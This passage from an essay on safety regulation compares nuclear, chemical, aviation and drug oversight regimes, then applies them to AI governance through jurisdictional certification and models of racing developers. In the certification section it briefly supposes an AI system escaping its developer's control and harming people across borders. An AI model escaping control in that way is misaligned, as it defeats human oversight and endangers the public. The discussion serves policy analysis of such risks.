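| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Over 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About one seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | High | About one seventh of the 1980s level |

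Performance at U.S. reactors still looks good by the regulator's measure. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the 95 operating reactors in its top category for 2025.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Hausman could compare reactors that changed owners with reactors that did not, but every utility joined INPO at the start, so there are no non-members to compare with. Other things changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement. Utilities gained experience with their reactors, and after the market reforms many owners lost more money whenever a reactor stopped. In ANS's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, INPO's Place said that the utilities' own teams deserve "the bulk of the credit".

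If stations with bad INPO scores later improved faster than others, or had more mishaps when they ignored INPO's advice, that would be decent evidence that the inspections matter. Outsiders cannot check this because INPO keeps the scores confidential.

INPO has also had at least one serious failure. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. INPO later treated the incident as a "defining moment" for the industry and made every American station review its safety culture.

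My best reading of this evidence would be too generous to INPO if it relied on the table alone.

The Peach Bottom case supports a narrower claim that INPO can find a badly run station and that its criticism has influence when the regulator is prepared to act.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear operators from around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international version of INPO. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and operators from different countries review one another's stations. INPO runs the Atlanta centre. Roughly every six years, a WANO review with foreign inspectors replaces INPO's evaluation at each American station. Soviet operators had learned little from Three Mile Island, and WANO gave them and their successors a regular way to hear about other operators'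 accidents.

WANO copied INPO's peer reviews and confidentiality, but it had much less power to make operators act on the findings. No insurer read all of its reports, as NEIL did with INPO's, and the regulators overseeing its members ranged from strict to very weak. Before Fukushima its reviews were voluntary, and some stations went many years without one.

The reviews also focused on how people ran and maintained a station, and mostly did not examine its design. TEPCO belonged to WANO, but such a review was unlikely to cover whether Fukushima Daiichi stood high enough above the sea or should have had its switchboards in the basement. After the 2011 disaster, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews and added emergency planning and some aspects of design to them.

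### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched its programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by the management researchers King and Lenox, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The Bhopal disaster had done much of the damage, and large companies realised that they could not repair the industry's reputation by improving only their own plants.

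The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to follow six codes containing over 100 management practices in total. The codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with local communities.

These codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

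Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

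#### Free-riding and adverse selection

A programme like this can fail because companies free-ride, enjoying the industry's better reputation without paying for safer plants. Suppose one company can spend $1 million on safety and save its industry $50 million that lost trust would have cost. If 27 companies share the benefit equally, each gains about $1.85 million, so the spending pays for itself. If 1,500 companies share it, each gains about $33,000, and a company that cares only about profit will leave the spending to others. Very large companies lose more when the industry's reputation suffers, which helps explain why firms such as DuPont would support a programme even if smaller firms did not do their part.

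The other danger is adverse selection, in which the programme attracts the companies that most need to hide how badly they are run. If nobody checks, such a company gains a lot from a badge that makes it look well run. If enough of these companies join, customers and neighbours can learn very little from the badge.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox (2000) looked for both problems in the 1987 to 1996 records of 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

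American factories must report how much they release of certain toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that a company must report to the authorities:

*weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger a report)*

The trigger is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. They classed a facility as dirty for its type if it released more than predicted.

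Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members because the association's existing members had been dirtier from the beginning. Adverse selection would also produce such a gap, but dirty companies did not rush to join after 1990, and clean ones did not leave.

King and Lenox used two statistical models to test whether the programme changed anything. The first compared members with non-members, allowing for differences in size, past emissions and other characteristics. In it, members improved more slowly. The second, a fixed-effects model, compared each company or facility with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between members and non-members. Here the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This second estimate depends on the few companies that joined late or left early, because those that belonged throughout the period contribute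 almost nothing to it.

There are several possible reasons for the slower improvement:

- Membership may have protected companies from public pressure, so they made less effort. This is the explanation King and Lenox favour.
- Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.
- Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. Non-members sped up after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before.

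The industry's weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade, so members were cutting their emissions too. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made them cleaner, but much weaker reason to think it made them dirtier.

#### Correcting for who joined

The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought that King and Lenox had not properly accounted for self-selection. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, members will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 1,523 companies with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, and looked for things that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at a given plant.

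The study mainly used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether a plant would be a member. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing plants like this one with similar non-member plants should give a better estimate of the effect of membership. The study also used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

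The method assumes that cleaning up the New Jersey plant does not make it easier to clean up the one in Louisiana. This assumption may be wrong if a company shares technology between its plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests and found no sign of a problem, though such tests cannot rule one out.

They found no fall in pollution intensity, which they measured as toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of membership ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Average pollution intensity was falling by about 6 percent a year anyway, so even a 2 percent reduction would equal only about four months of ordinary progress. In some versions of the analysis, members' pollution intensity was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A later analysis of 3,278 plants put the average increase in pollution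 at 15.9 percent.

The two research teams used different methods, but neither found the reduction that members had promised under the pollution code. It remains uncertain whether the programme caused members to pollute more.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists got a very different result when they studied accidents instead of pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) covered 1,867 companies with 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants per year, a fall of 69 percent.

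In the raw numbers, however, member plants had more accidents than non-member plants. Slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 non-member plants, counting only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran claim that members ran more dangerous plants and would have had many more accidents without the programme.

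To estimate how many more, the researchers again needed something that affected membership but not accidents, and they used the share of a company's pollution that came under strict federal air rules. Companies that had to cut this pollution anyway gave up less by joining, and the researchers argued that filters and incinerators for exhaust gases have little to do with preventing explosions or falls.

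There are good reasons to distrust the 69 percent figure. The result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The estimates also contradict one another. According to the model, without Responsible Care, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants per year, but 6.70 of the kinds that the safety codes addressed. The first number should include the second, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

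A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants per year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, which implies a rate of 2.25 without the programme and a fall of about 29 percent. This estimate looks more believable, but matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured.

#### Why the results might differ

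The two findings are consistent, because a company can prevent accidents without polluting less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to differences in costs and benefits. A plant with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and legal claims, and its workers have a strong reason to cooperate. Managers can also do a lot to prevent accidents by being more attentive, which Responsible Care encouraged by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and no law restricted some of the chemicals involved, so companies saved little by releasing less.

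If this is right, a voluntary programme works best where safety is already profitable but managers have neglected it, and badly where safety costs money and the harm falls on other people. Bhopal-scale disasters have features of both cases, since they can ruin the company but most of the victims live outside the plant. The study covered only 304 accidents, none remotely like Bhopal, so it provides little evidence about whether Responsible Care made such a disaster less likely.

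### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

The programmes differed in several ways at once:

| | INPO | WANO before Fukushima | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | INPO staff and people from other utilities | People from other operators | The company itself |
| What a laggard risked | Its insurance, and closure by the NRC | Embarrassment, and whatever its own regulator did | Expulsion in theory |
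| Membership | Every US operator, 27 companies in 2007 | Operators worldwide | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies |
| What members shared | Reputation, insurance and liability | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation |

With so few programmes, nobody can work out from the table which difference mattered most. Other evidence helps a little.

Both teams that studied pollution recommended outside verification. Responsible Care made certification by an outside body compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is evidence against the idea that an outside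 check is enough by itself. A certifier can confirm that a company has the required procedures but may not have the power to close a dangerous plant. Voluntary commitments by AI companies could have the same weakness even if auditors checked them.

The case for penalties is stronger. Peach Bottom's managers ignored INPO until the NRC closed the reactors, and King and Lenox, citing Rees, describe the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that from 2004 to 2009 offshore oil workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the difference to different regulators and safety cultures. In the United States, the industry's main lobbying group also wrote its safety standards,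 and one industry representative said these increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator".

INPO's small membership made free-riding easier to spot and less attractive. It also helped that no nuclear operator could stay out of the programme, whereas most chemical companies avoided Responsible Care by not joining the trade association.

Nuclear utilities share a reputation, but a badly run station is also a direct financial risk to its competitors. Under American law, the owners of all the reactors must help to pay for a serious accident at any one of them, and their contributions can exceed $100 million per reactor. They also depend on NEIL, their joint insurer, when a plant suffers costly damage. James Ellis, a retired admiral who led INPO, listed insurance rates, industry pressure and the involvement of chief executives among the reasons it works. The title of his CISAC talk at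 Stanford, *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, continues with the question of why the model can't be replicated.

A shared reputation is a weaker bond, partly because a programme can repair it without making anyone safer. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how accidents at one chemical company harmed others. (This Barnett is a management researcher, not the airline statistician.) The harm to other companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its programme. This helped the members, but it also meant each had less to lose from a careless competitor.

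In 2025 staff at the NRC, the regulator behind INPO, proposed cutting routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30, and inspectors had already moved to the minimum number of checks in July. An executive order had directed the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens". If American plants remain as safe with a less active NRC, INPO may be able to do more by itself than Peach Bottom suggests, but finding out could take many years of operation.

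## Audits, bans and conditions imposed across borders

INPO could count on a regulator to close an American reactor, but nobody can shut down another country's airlines, drug factories or reactors. Strict governments have still pressed foreign operators to improve, mostly by deciding which of them may sell to their citizens and sometimes by paying for the improvements.

### Auditing governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets minimum safety standards that its 193 member states are supposed to enforce. Accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began auditing the states.

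ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes how this works. Auditors assess the government, not its airlines. They go through a list of up to 790 questions covering eight "critical elements" of oversight: aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and the resolution of known safety problems. The state's score is

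*effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100*

A bad score has little direct effect on a state, because ICAO cannot ground anyone's aircraft. ICAO relies mainly on publicity. If auditors find an especially serious problem, it declares a "significant safety concern" and puts a red flag beside the country's name on its website. FlightGlobal reports that at a Montreal conference of aviation chiefs from 153 states, the chairman persuaded many developing countries to support publishing all the audit results.

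The average score of the 159 states with enough data rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. Scores for the first five elements, which cover laws, staff and manuals, rose by 9.6 points on average, but scores for enforcement, which covers licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems, rose by only about 3.7 points. In 2024, states in western and central Africa averaged 83 percent for their aviation laws and 36 percent for resolving the problems they had found.

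The results of repeat audits are also mixed. In 50 cases a state's score rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and in 39 it fell, by an average of 15.3. ICAO interprets this as a sign that the programme works. But ICAO chooses states for repeat audits partly because of poor earlier results, and a state that has just had an unusually bad audit tends to do better next time even if the programme has no effect.

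Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 even though air traffic has grown a lot. ICAO attributes this partly to its audits, along with better technology and other safety measures. Nobody can say how much the audits contributed, because ICAO has audited nearly every state, leaving almost none for comparison. The six it has never audited include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

### Thailand's ten years in Category 2

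The American regulator, the FAA, judges foreign governments on the same eight elements, but their airlines lose business if the result is bad. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* says that the agency rates a country's ability to follow ICAO's standards, not the ability of individual airlines. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its authority licenses and oversees airlines as ICAO requires, and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start or expand services to the United States, or operate flights under a code shared with an American airline.

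ICAO gave Thailand a red flag on 18 June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating later that year. According to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), the FAA's reasons were a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods.

ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, according to *Thailand red flag lifted* by CAAT, the Thai regulator. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until 22 April 2025, after beginning a reassessment in November 2024 and listing 36 faults for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*. One possible reason for the delay is that Thai airlines earn most of their money on routes that do not go to America, so the downgrade hurt them less than it would have hurt a Mexican airline, for example.

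Thailand's regulator almost certainly improved. It is harder to tell whether Thai flights became safer, because fatal airline crashes in a single country are too rare to compare the years before and after. The FAA seems to have concluded that a rating alone is not enough, and in 2022 it changed its policy to work more closely with foreign regulators before and after it assesses them.

### Europe's list of banned airlines

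European countries used to ban foreign airlines separately, which did not work well. When some of them banned one airline, it flew its passengers to the nearest airports in countries that still let it land, then took them the rest of the way by bus. In 2005 a series of crashes killed many Europeans, and the next year the EU introduced a single list of banned airlines.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) describes the checks behind the EU's list of banned airlines. Inspectors at European airports check parked foreign aircraft against a 53-item checklist, which includes the pilots' licences, the safety equipment and the condition of the plane. The Commission also considers accidents and ICAO's audits. Since 2014, foreign airlines have needed a safety authorisation from the EU's aviation agency before flying to Europe.

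The Commission can ban one airline, or every airline from a country whose regulator is not doing its job. A banned airline loses its European routes and pays more for insurance. It may also struggle to borrow money, and some countries outside Europe unofficially follow the Commission's list. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* counts 154 banned airlines in June 2026, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia. Most of these airlines are therefore banned because of their government, so a careful airline in a badly regulated country gets the same treatment as a careless one.

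#### Did the bans make airlines safer?

Some governments responded to the bans. Kazakh officials and airlines told the Commission's researchers that the ban on Kazakhstan made air safety a political priority for several years, until the country had reformed enough to get off the list. Kyrgyzstan took much longer. The EU banned its airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* reports that the Kyrgyz authority had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban.

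The Commission's best numbers come from inspections of parked aircraft. The average score, which counts faults per inspection and gives serious ones more weight, fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in February 2018. Some of that fall would have happened even if no airline had changed, because inspectors stop seeing the planes of banned airlines. Suppose nine tenths of the inspected flights score 1 and the rest score 6, for an average of 1.5. If the EU bans the worst tenth, the average drops by a third, to 1. The Commission also says that some airlines with poor standards stay away from Europe to avoid an investigation, which would lower the average in the same way.

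The rest of the evidence is weaker. The Commission was evaluating its own policy, and it relied heavily on interviews and surveys. Its case studies covered Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia, all chosen from countries that had already come off the list. By June 2018 the airlines of seven countries had come off, while several other countries banned in 2006 were still on it. None of this evidence includes a comparison of crashes before and after a ban.

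A ban could even make an airline less safe. People from affected countries told the researchers that the lost income made improvements harder to afford. The Commission responds that it offers technical help and warns governments privately before imposing a ban. Both sides may be right, since a warning helps governments with the money and staff to act on it, and those that end up on the list often have neither.

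### Audits as a condition of doing business

Airlines put pressure on one another too. Their trade body, IATA, runs an audit that covers an airline's management, flight operations, maintenance, cabin crew and cargo, and the airline has to repeat it every two years. IATA requires its members to pass, and many large airlines ask the same of partners whose flights they sell under their own names. An airline that fails can lose its IATA membership and its partners.

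Registered airlines have a lower accident rate than unregistered ones, partly because of which airlines apply and what they fly. IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety* (2024) presents the gap as proof of the audit's "positive results". A better test would compare the same airlines' accident rates before and after their first audit.

### Airlines that stay at home

All these measures depend on the airline wanting something from abroad. The EU banned every Nepalese airline in December 2013, but this gave it almost no influence over Yeti Airlines, which flew only within Nepal and kept operating. In January 2023 one of Yeti's planes crashed near Pokhara airport, killing all 72 people aboard. Nepal's mountains make flying dangerous for any airline, so the crash does not prove that Yeti was careless.

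The EU can blacklist an airline to warn travellers, even if the airline never flies to Europe. European tourists may heed the warning, but most passengers on domestic flights in poor countries live there and have no safer airline to choose.

bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026) reports that Asman, Kyrgyzstan's two-year-old flagship airline, started as a regional carrier because the ban kept it from flying to Europe. Other operators have tried to escape a ban by moving their planes, managers and staff to a country not on the list. The Commission says it investigated these successor airlines as well.

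Russian airlines had even less to lose from an EU safety ban, because European sanctions had already closed EU airspace to them in February 2022. The EU added them to its safety list that April because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned planes without valid certificates.

### Medicines for export and medicines for home

Drug regulators have a similar power over foreign factories. The FDA inspects plants that supply Americans and can tell border officials to hold a plant's drugs without testing them. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 drugs from two Indian factories owned by Ranbaxy, then one of the world's largest makers of generics. Five years later the company pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and lying to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

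The power to block imports depends on the quality of inspections, and the FDA had weakened its inspections of Indian factories by routinely announcing them in advance.

Countries without a strong regulator can rely on a WHO scheme called prequalification. WHO reviews the evidence for a medicine and inspects the factory. UN agencies and large donors use WHO's list when they buy, so a manufacturer that fails can lose very large orders. In 2004 WHO removed several Indian HIV drugs from the list because of faulty data from the laboratories that had tested them. But the scheme concentrates on products that donors buy, such as vaccines and drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so a small firm selling cough syrup to local pharmacies has no reason to apply.

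India's laws make it easier to hold exported medicines to a different standard from those sold at home. Bukhari (2025) explains in *Toxic Cough Syrup, Weak Oversight* that the national regulator approves exports, while the states license and inspect the thousands of small and medium-sized firms that supply the home market. State regulators often lack trained inspectors and proper laboratories.

After Indian syrups killed children in The Gambia and Uzbekistan, India began requiring exporters of cough syrup in June 2023 to have each consignment tested by an approved laboratory. It did not require this for syrup sold in India, so Coldrif never had to pass the test.

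"Export standard" can mean very different things, depending on the destination. The syrups that killed children in The Gambia were exports too. A factory has to satisfy the FDA to sell to the United States, but it might not have had to satisfy anyone to sell to a poor country. According to Bukhari, authorities in countries from The Gambia to Indonesia now demand independent tests of Indian medicines before anyone can distribute them. A small importing country can therefore also make access to its market conditional on testing, provided it has a laboratory it can trust.

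### India's revised factory rules

India has also tried to raise the standard for every manufacturer. At the end of 2023, the government published a much stricter version of Schedule M, the annex to the national drug rules that sets out good manufacturing practice (GMP) for premises, testing and records. The new version is closer to WHO's standards. Manufacturers now have to manage quality risks systematically, review their products regularly and check their suppliers.

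Companies with annual sales above 2.5 billion rupees, about $30 million, had six months to comply. Smaller ones had a year, and the government later gave those that submitted an upgrade plan until 31 December 2025. The government reasoned that small firms could not afford to rebuild their factories so quickly, but the longer deadlines gave the most time to the kind of firm that had the weakest standards.

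The extension probably did not cause the Coldrif deaths. Sresan made the contaminated batch in May 2025, before the extended deadline, but the old rules already required it to test its ingredients. Sresan ignored those rules for years, so there is little reason to think it would have obeyed stricter ones.

Enforcement has increased, mostly in bursts. In 2024 national and state inspectors visited more than 400 premises and issued warnings, suspensions or closure orders to a large fraction of them. The national audit of cough syrup makers after the Coldrif deaths had led to 850 notices by February 2026. These show that inspectors found problems, but not that the factories now test every drum. A retired scientist told Bukhari that after each scandal "the checks fade again", and closed factories sometimes reopen under new names or owners. The revised rules will have made a difference if inspectors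 keep visiting in years without such deaths.

### What happened to the other RBMKs

After Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear programme finally fixed the faults it had known about for years. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* gives most of the figures:

| | Before the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Extra absorbers fixed in the core | As few as 1 | 80 to 90 |
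| Normal operating margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Reactivity added by losing all the water | 4 to 5β | About β |
| Time to insert the control rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Fast emergency system | None | 24 rods, removing at least 2β within 2.5 seconds |

Engineers also replaced the control rods, so that a fully raised rod no longer left water beneath it for the graphite to push out. Control rooms got a display of the operating margin, and staff could no longer switch off the emergency systems while the reactor was running.

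The best reason to think these changes worked is that they dealt directly with what destroyed Unit 4. The accident record also suggests that they worked, but one explosion is weak evidence. The reactors' start and closure dates imply that RBMKs had run for roughly 85 reactor-years when Unit 4 exploded, and for roughly another 480 by the end of 2024 without a similar accident. At a rate of one explosion per 85 reactor-years, the chance of none in the next 480 would be well under 1 percent. But the true rate before the accident may have been much lower. If the danger had stayed the same throughout, a single explosion would still have had a 15 percent chance of falling in the first 85 of the 565 reactor-years. The reactors still have a positive void coefficient and no Western-style containment building.

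#### Who paid

The Soviet state paid for the first changes and had the new emergency system working at the Ignalina and Leningrad stations by 1987 and 1988, years before any Western money arrived. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments helped pay for further work. From 1993, many of them contributed to the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Sweden separately paid for improvements at Ignalina, which is across the Baltic Sea from Sweden.

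The donors wanted these reactors closed, not just improved. When Lithuania took money from the fund in 1994, it agreed not to replace Ignalina's ageing fuel tubes, a commitment that would limit how long the reactors could run. The EU then made closure a condition of membership. Lithuania shut one reactor at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009, and the EU has contributed more than a billion euros towards the costs.

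Lithuania gave up its main source of electricity at the EU's demand because it wanted EU membership more. In a 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the second reactor running for longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

Ukraine kept Chernobyl's other reactors running after the accident because it needed the electricity. In 1995 it agreed with the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the European Commission to close the station by 2000 in return for grants and loans. The last reactor stopped in December 2000, more than 14 years after the explosion.

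#### The reactors still running

Every RBMK still running is in Russia. At most seven remain in 2026, since the World Nuclear Association's count of eight includes Kursk 2, which shut down in January 2024. The association's schedule had Leningrad 3 closing in 2025 and Leningrad 4 in 2026, though Russia often extends its reactors' licences. Smolensk 3 could run until 2050.

Russia accepted the technical changes, which were in its own interest, but nobody offered it anything it wanted enough to close the reactors early. It was not applying to join the EU, and it could pay for its own nuclear industry. The leaders' safety standards were applied to some extent at all the RBMKs, but only Lithuania and Ukraine acted on the leaders' decision that such reactors should not exist.

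### Where each kind of pressure fails

Conditions on market access have had the clearest effects. They pushed Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to reform and closed Ignalina. They work when the operator or its government wants to enter a market that the stricter country controls, and they weaken as the operator's home market grows. Stricter countries also need to act together, as the case of the airline that bused its passengers showed.

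Money can influence an operator that has no interest in foreign customers, as it did at Chernobyl. But somebody has to keep paying, and the operator may learn that a dangerous plant gives it leverage in negotiations. Ukraine held out for years over what it would get for closing Chernobyl. Paying also does little to change an operator such as Sresan, which could already afford the test it skipped.

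Technical help works best when the problem is a lack of knowledge or trained staff. Between 2014 and 2024, states improved more on staff qualifications (up 14.7 points) than on any other part of ICAO's audit. They improved least on resolving known safety problems. That often requires taking on a powerful local airline, and foreign experts who train inspectors cannot make a minister support an inspector who grounds the national airline.

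Publicizing unsafe operators takes little effort, but it works only if customers pay attention and can go elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8 percent of Europeans said they would book with an airline on the list. But only half had heard of the list, and 12 percent checked it before flying. Patients taking generic drugs are worse off because they usually cannot find out which factory made their medicine.

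Operators can escape all four if they have a protected home market, enough money, adequate technical knowledge and a government that does not mind criticism. Russia's nuclear industry comes close. Small operators such as Sresan can also escape because nobody abroad has heard of them.

### Certifying whole countries for AI

Several proposals for AI borrow from aviation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested an international organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. It pointed to ICAO in aviation, the International Maritime Organization in shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which countries check one another's rules against money laundering. Future regulations might also limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly, which would give those countries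 a reason to accept help.

Robert Trager and colleagues developed the idea in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023), one of the works that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites. Their plan, called jurisdictional certification, would work like this:

1. Governments agree on standards for overseeing AI developers.
2. An international organisation certifies countries that enforce those standards. It does not certify companies or AI systems.
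3. Certified countries refuse to import goods that uncertified countries made using AI.
4. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

The plan has two advantages. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the international organisation would need to see fewer commercial secrets. It would also give a country that does not care about AI safety a commercial reason to regulate, as the European ban did for Kazakhstan.

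Aviation also suggests how a similar system for AI could fail. Governments might pass the necessary laws and then not enforce them, as ICAO's scores suggest many have done. A certificate for a country's oversight would also be little evidence that any particular developer was careful. The United States would easily have passed an assessment of its aviation oversight in 2018, while its regulator was overlooking the faults in the 737 MAX.

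Enforcement would be harder than in aviation because an aircraft has to land where inspectors can see it. A developer can send a model across a border as a file, and customs officers cannot easily tell whether AI helped to design a car part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a related problem with copying the money-laundering rules, which governments can enforce through banks. A developer that runs its own computers may not depend on any such intermediary. Control over chips would help as long as uncertified countries could not make or smuggle in enough of them.

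ICAO also had a set of agreed technical standards to audit against. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that there is no international consensus on AI's risks and that governance may end up split among overlapping institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses the aviation and shipping systems and concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

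Certification would be hardest to impose on a country with its own chips, capable developers and a large home market, because it could refuse to take part and lose relatively little. Such a refusal is tolerable in aviation, since an airline that flies only at home mostly endangers people there. But if an AI system escaped its developer's control, it could harm people in countries that had never allowed the developer to operate there.

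## Models of competing developers, and how AI differs from the older industries

If an AI accident could cross borders, everyone's safety would depend on every developer. In the extreme case, which economists call a weakest-link problem, safety depends entirely on the least careful developer. A calculation shows when AI would come close to that extreme, but it treats each developer's level of care as fixed, and competing developers may become less careful over time.

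### One careless developer among ten

Suppose developer *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the developers' accidents are independent. The world gets through the year safely only if every developer does, so

*chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)*

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. Take nine careful developers at 0.1 percent each and one laggard at 5 percent:

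| | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| As described | 5.9% |
| The laggard halves its risk | 3.4% |
| All nine careful developers halve theirs | 5.4% |
| The laggard shuts down | 0.9% |

Making the least careful developer safer reduces risk far more than making all the others safer. But fifty careful developers would together add about as much risk as that one, so this isn't a pure weakest-link problem.

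The example assumes that the laggard is 50 times as dangerous as the others, but nobody has measured that ratio for AI. In 2025, airlines that were not on IATA's audit registry had 2.6 times the accident rate of those that were. With a ratio of 2.6, the laggard would account for 22 percent of the expected catastrophes, compared with 85 percent in the example.

Expected harm depends as much on the severity of an accident as on its probability. The nine careful developers have a combined risk of about 0.9 percent a year, which is 18 percent of the laggard's 5 percent. If the laggard's systems are weaker and can do less than 18 percent as much harm as the careful developers' systems, the careful developers account for more of the expected harm.

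Shared alignment techniques would break the assumption of independence. If all ten developers use the same technique, and it has a 5 percent chance of failing disastrously in a given year, the total risk rises to 10.6 percent. Shutting down the laggard still leaves a risk of 5.9 percent.

### Racing to the precipice

Each developer's choice of how much risk to take affects the others. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives a small example with two developers, each of which earns 1 if both play safe. Taking a risk triples a developer's own payoff but adds an independent 50 percent chance that both get nothing. If one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and its rival 0.5. If both do, each can expect 0.75. Each developer gains by taking the risk whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither took it.

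The best-known model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It makes these assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c − s* builds the first AI, so skimping on safety helps a team win.
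- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' systems don't matter.
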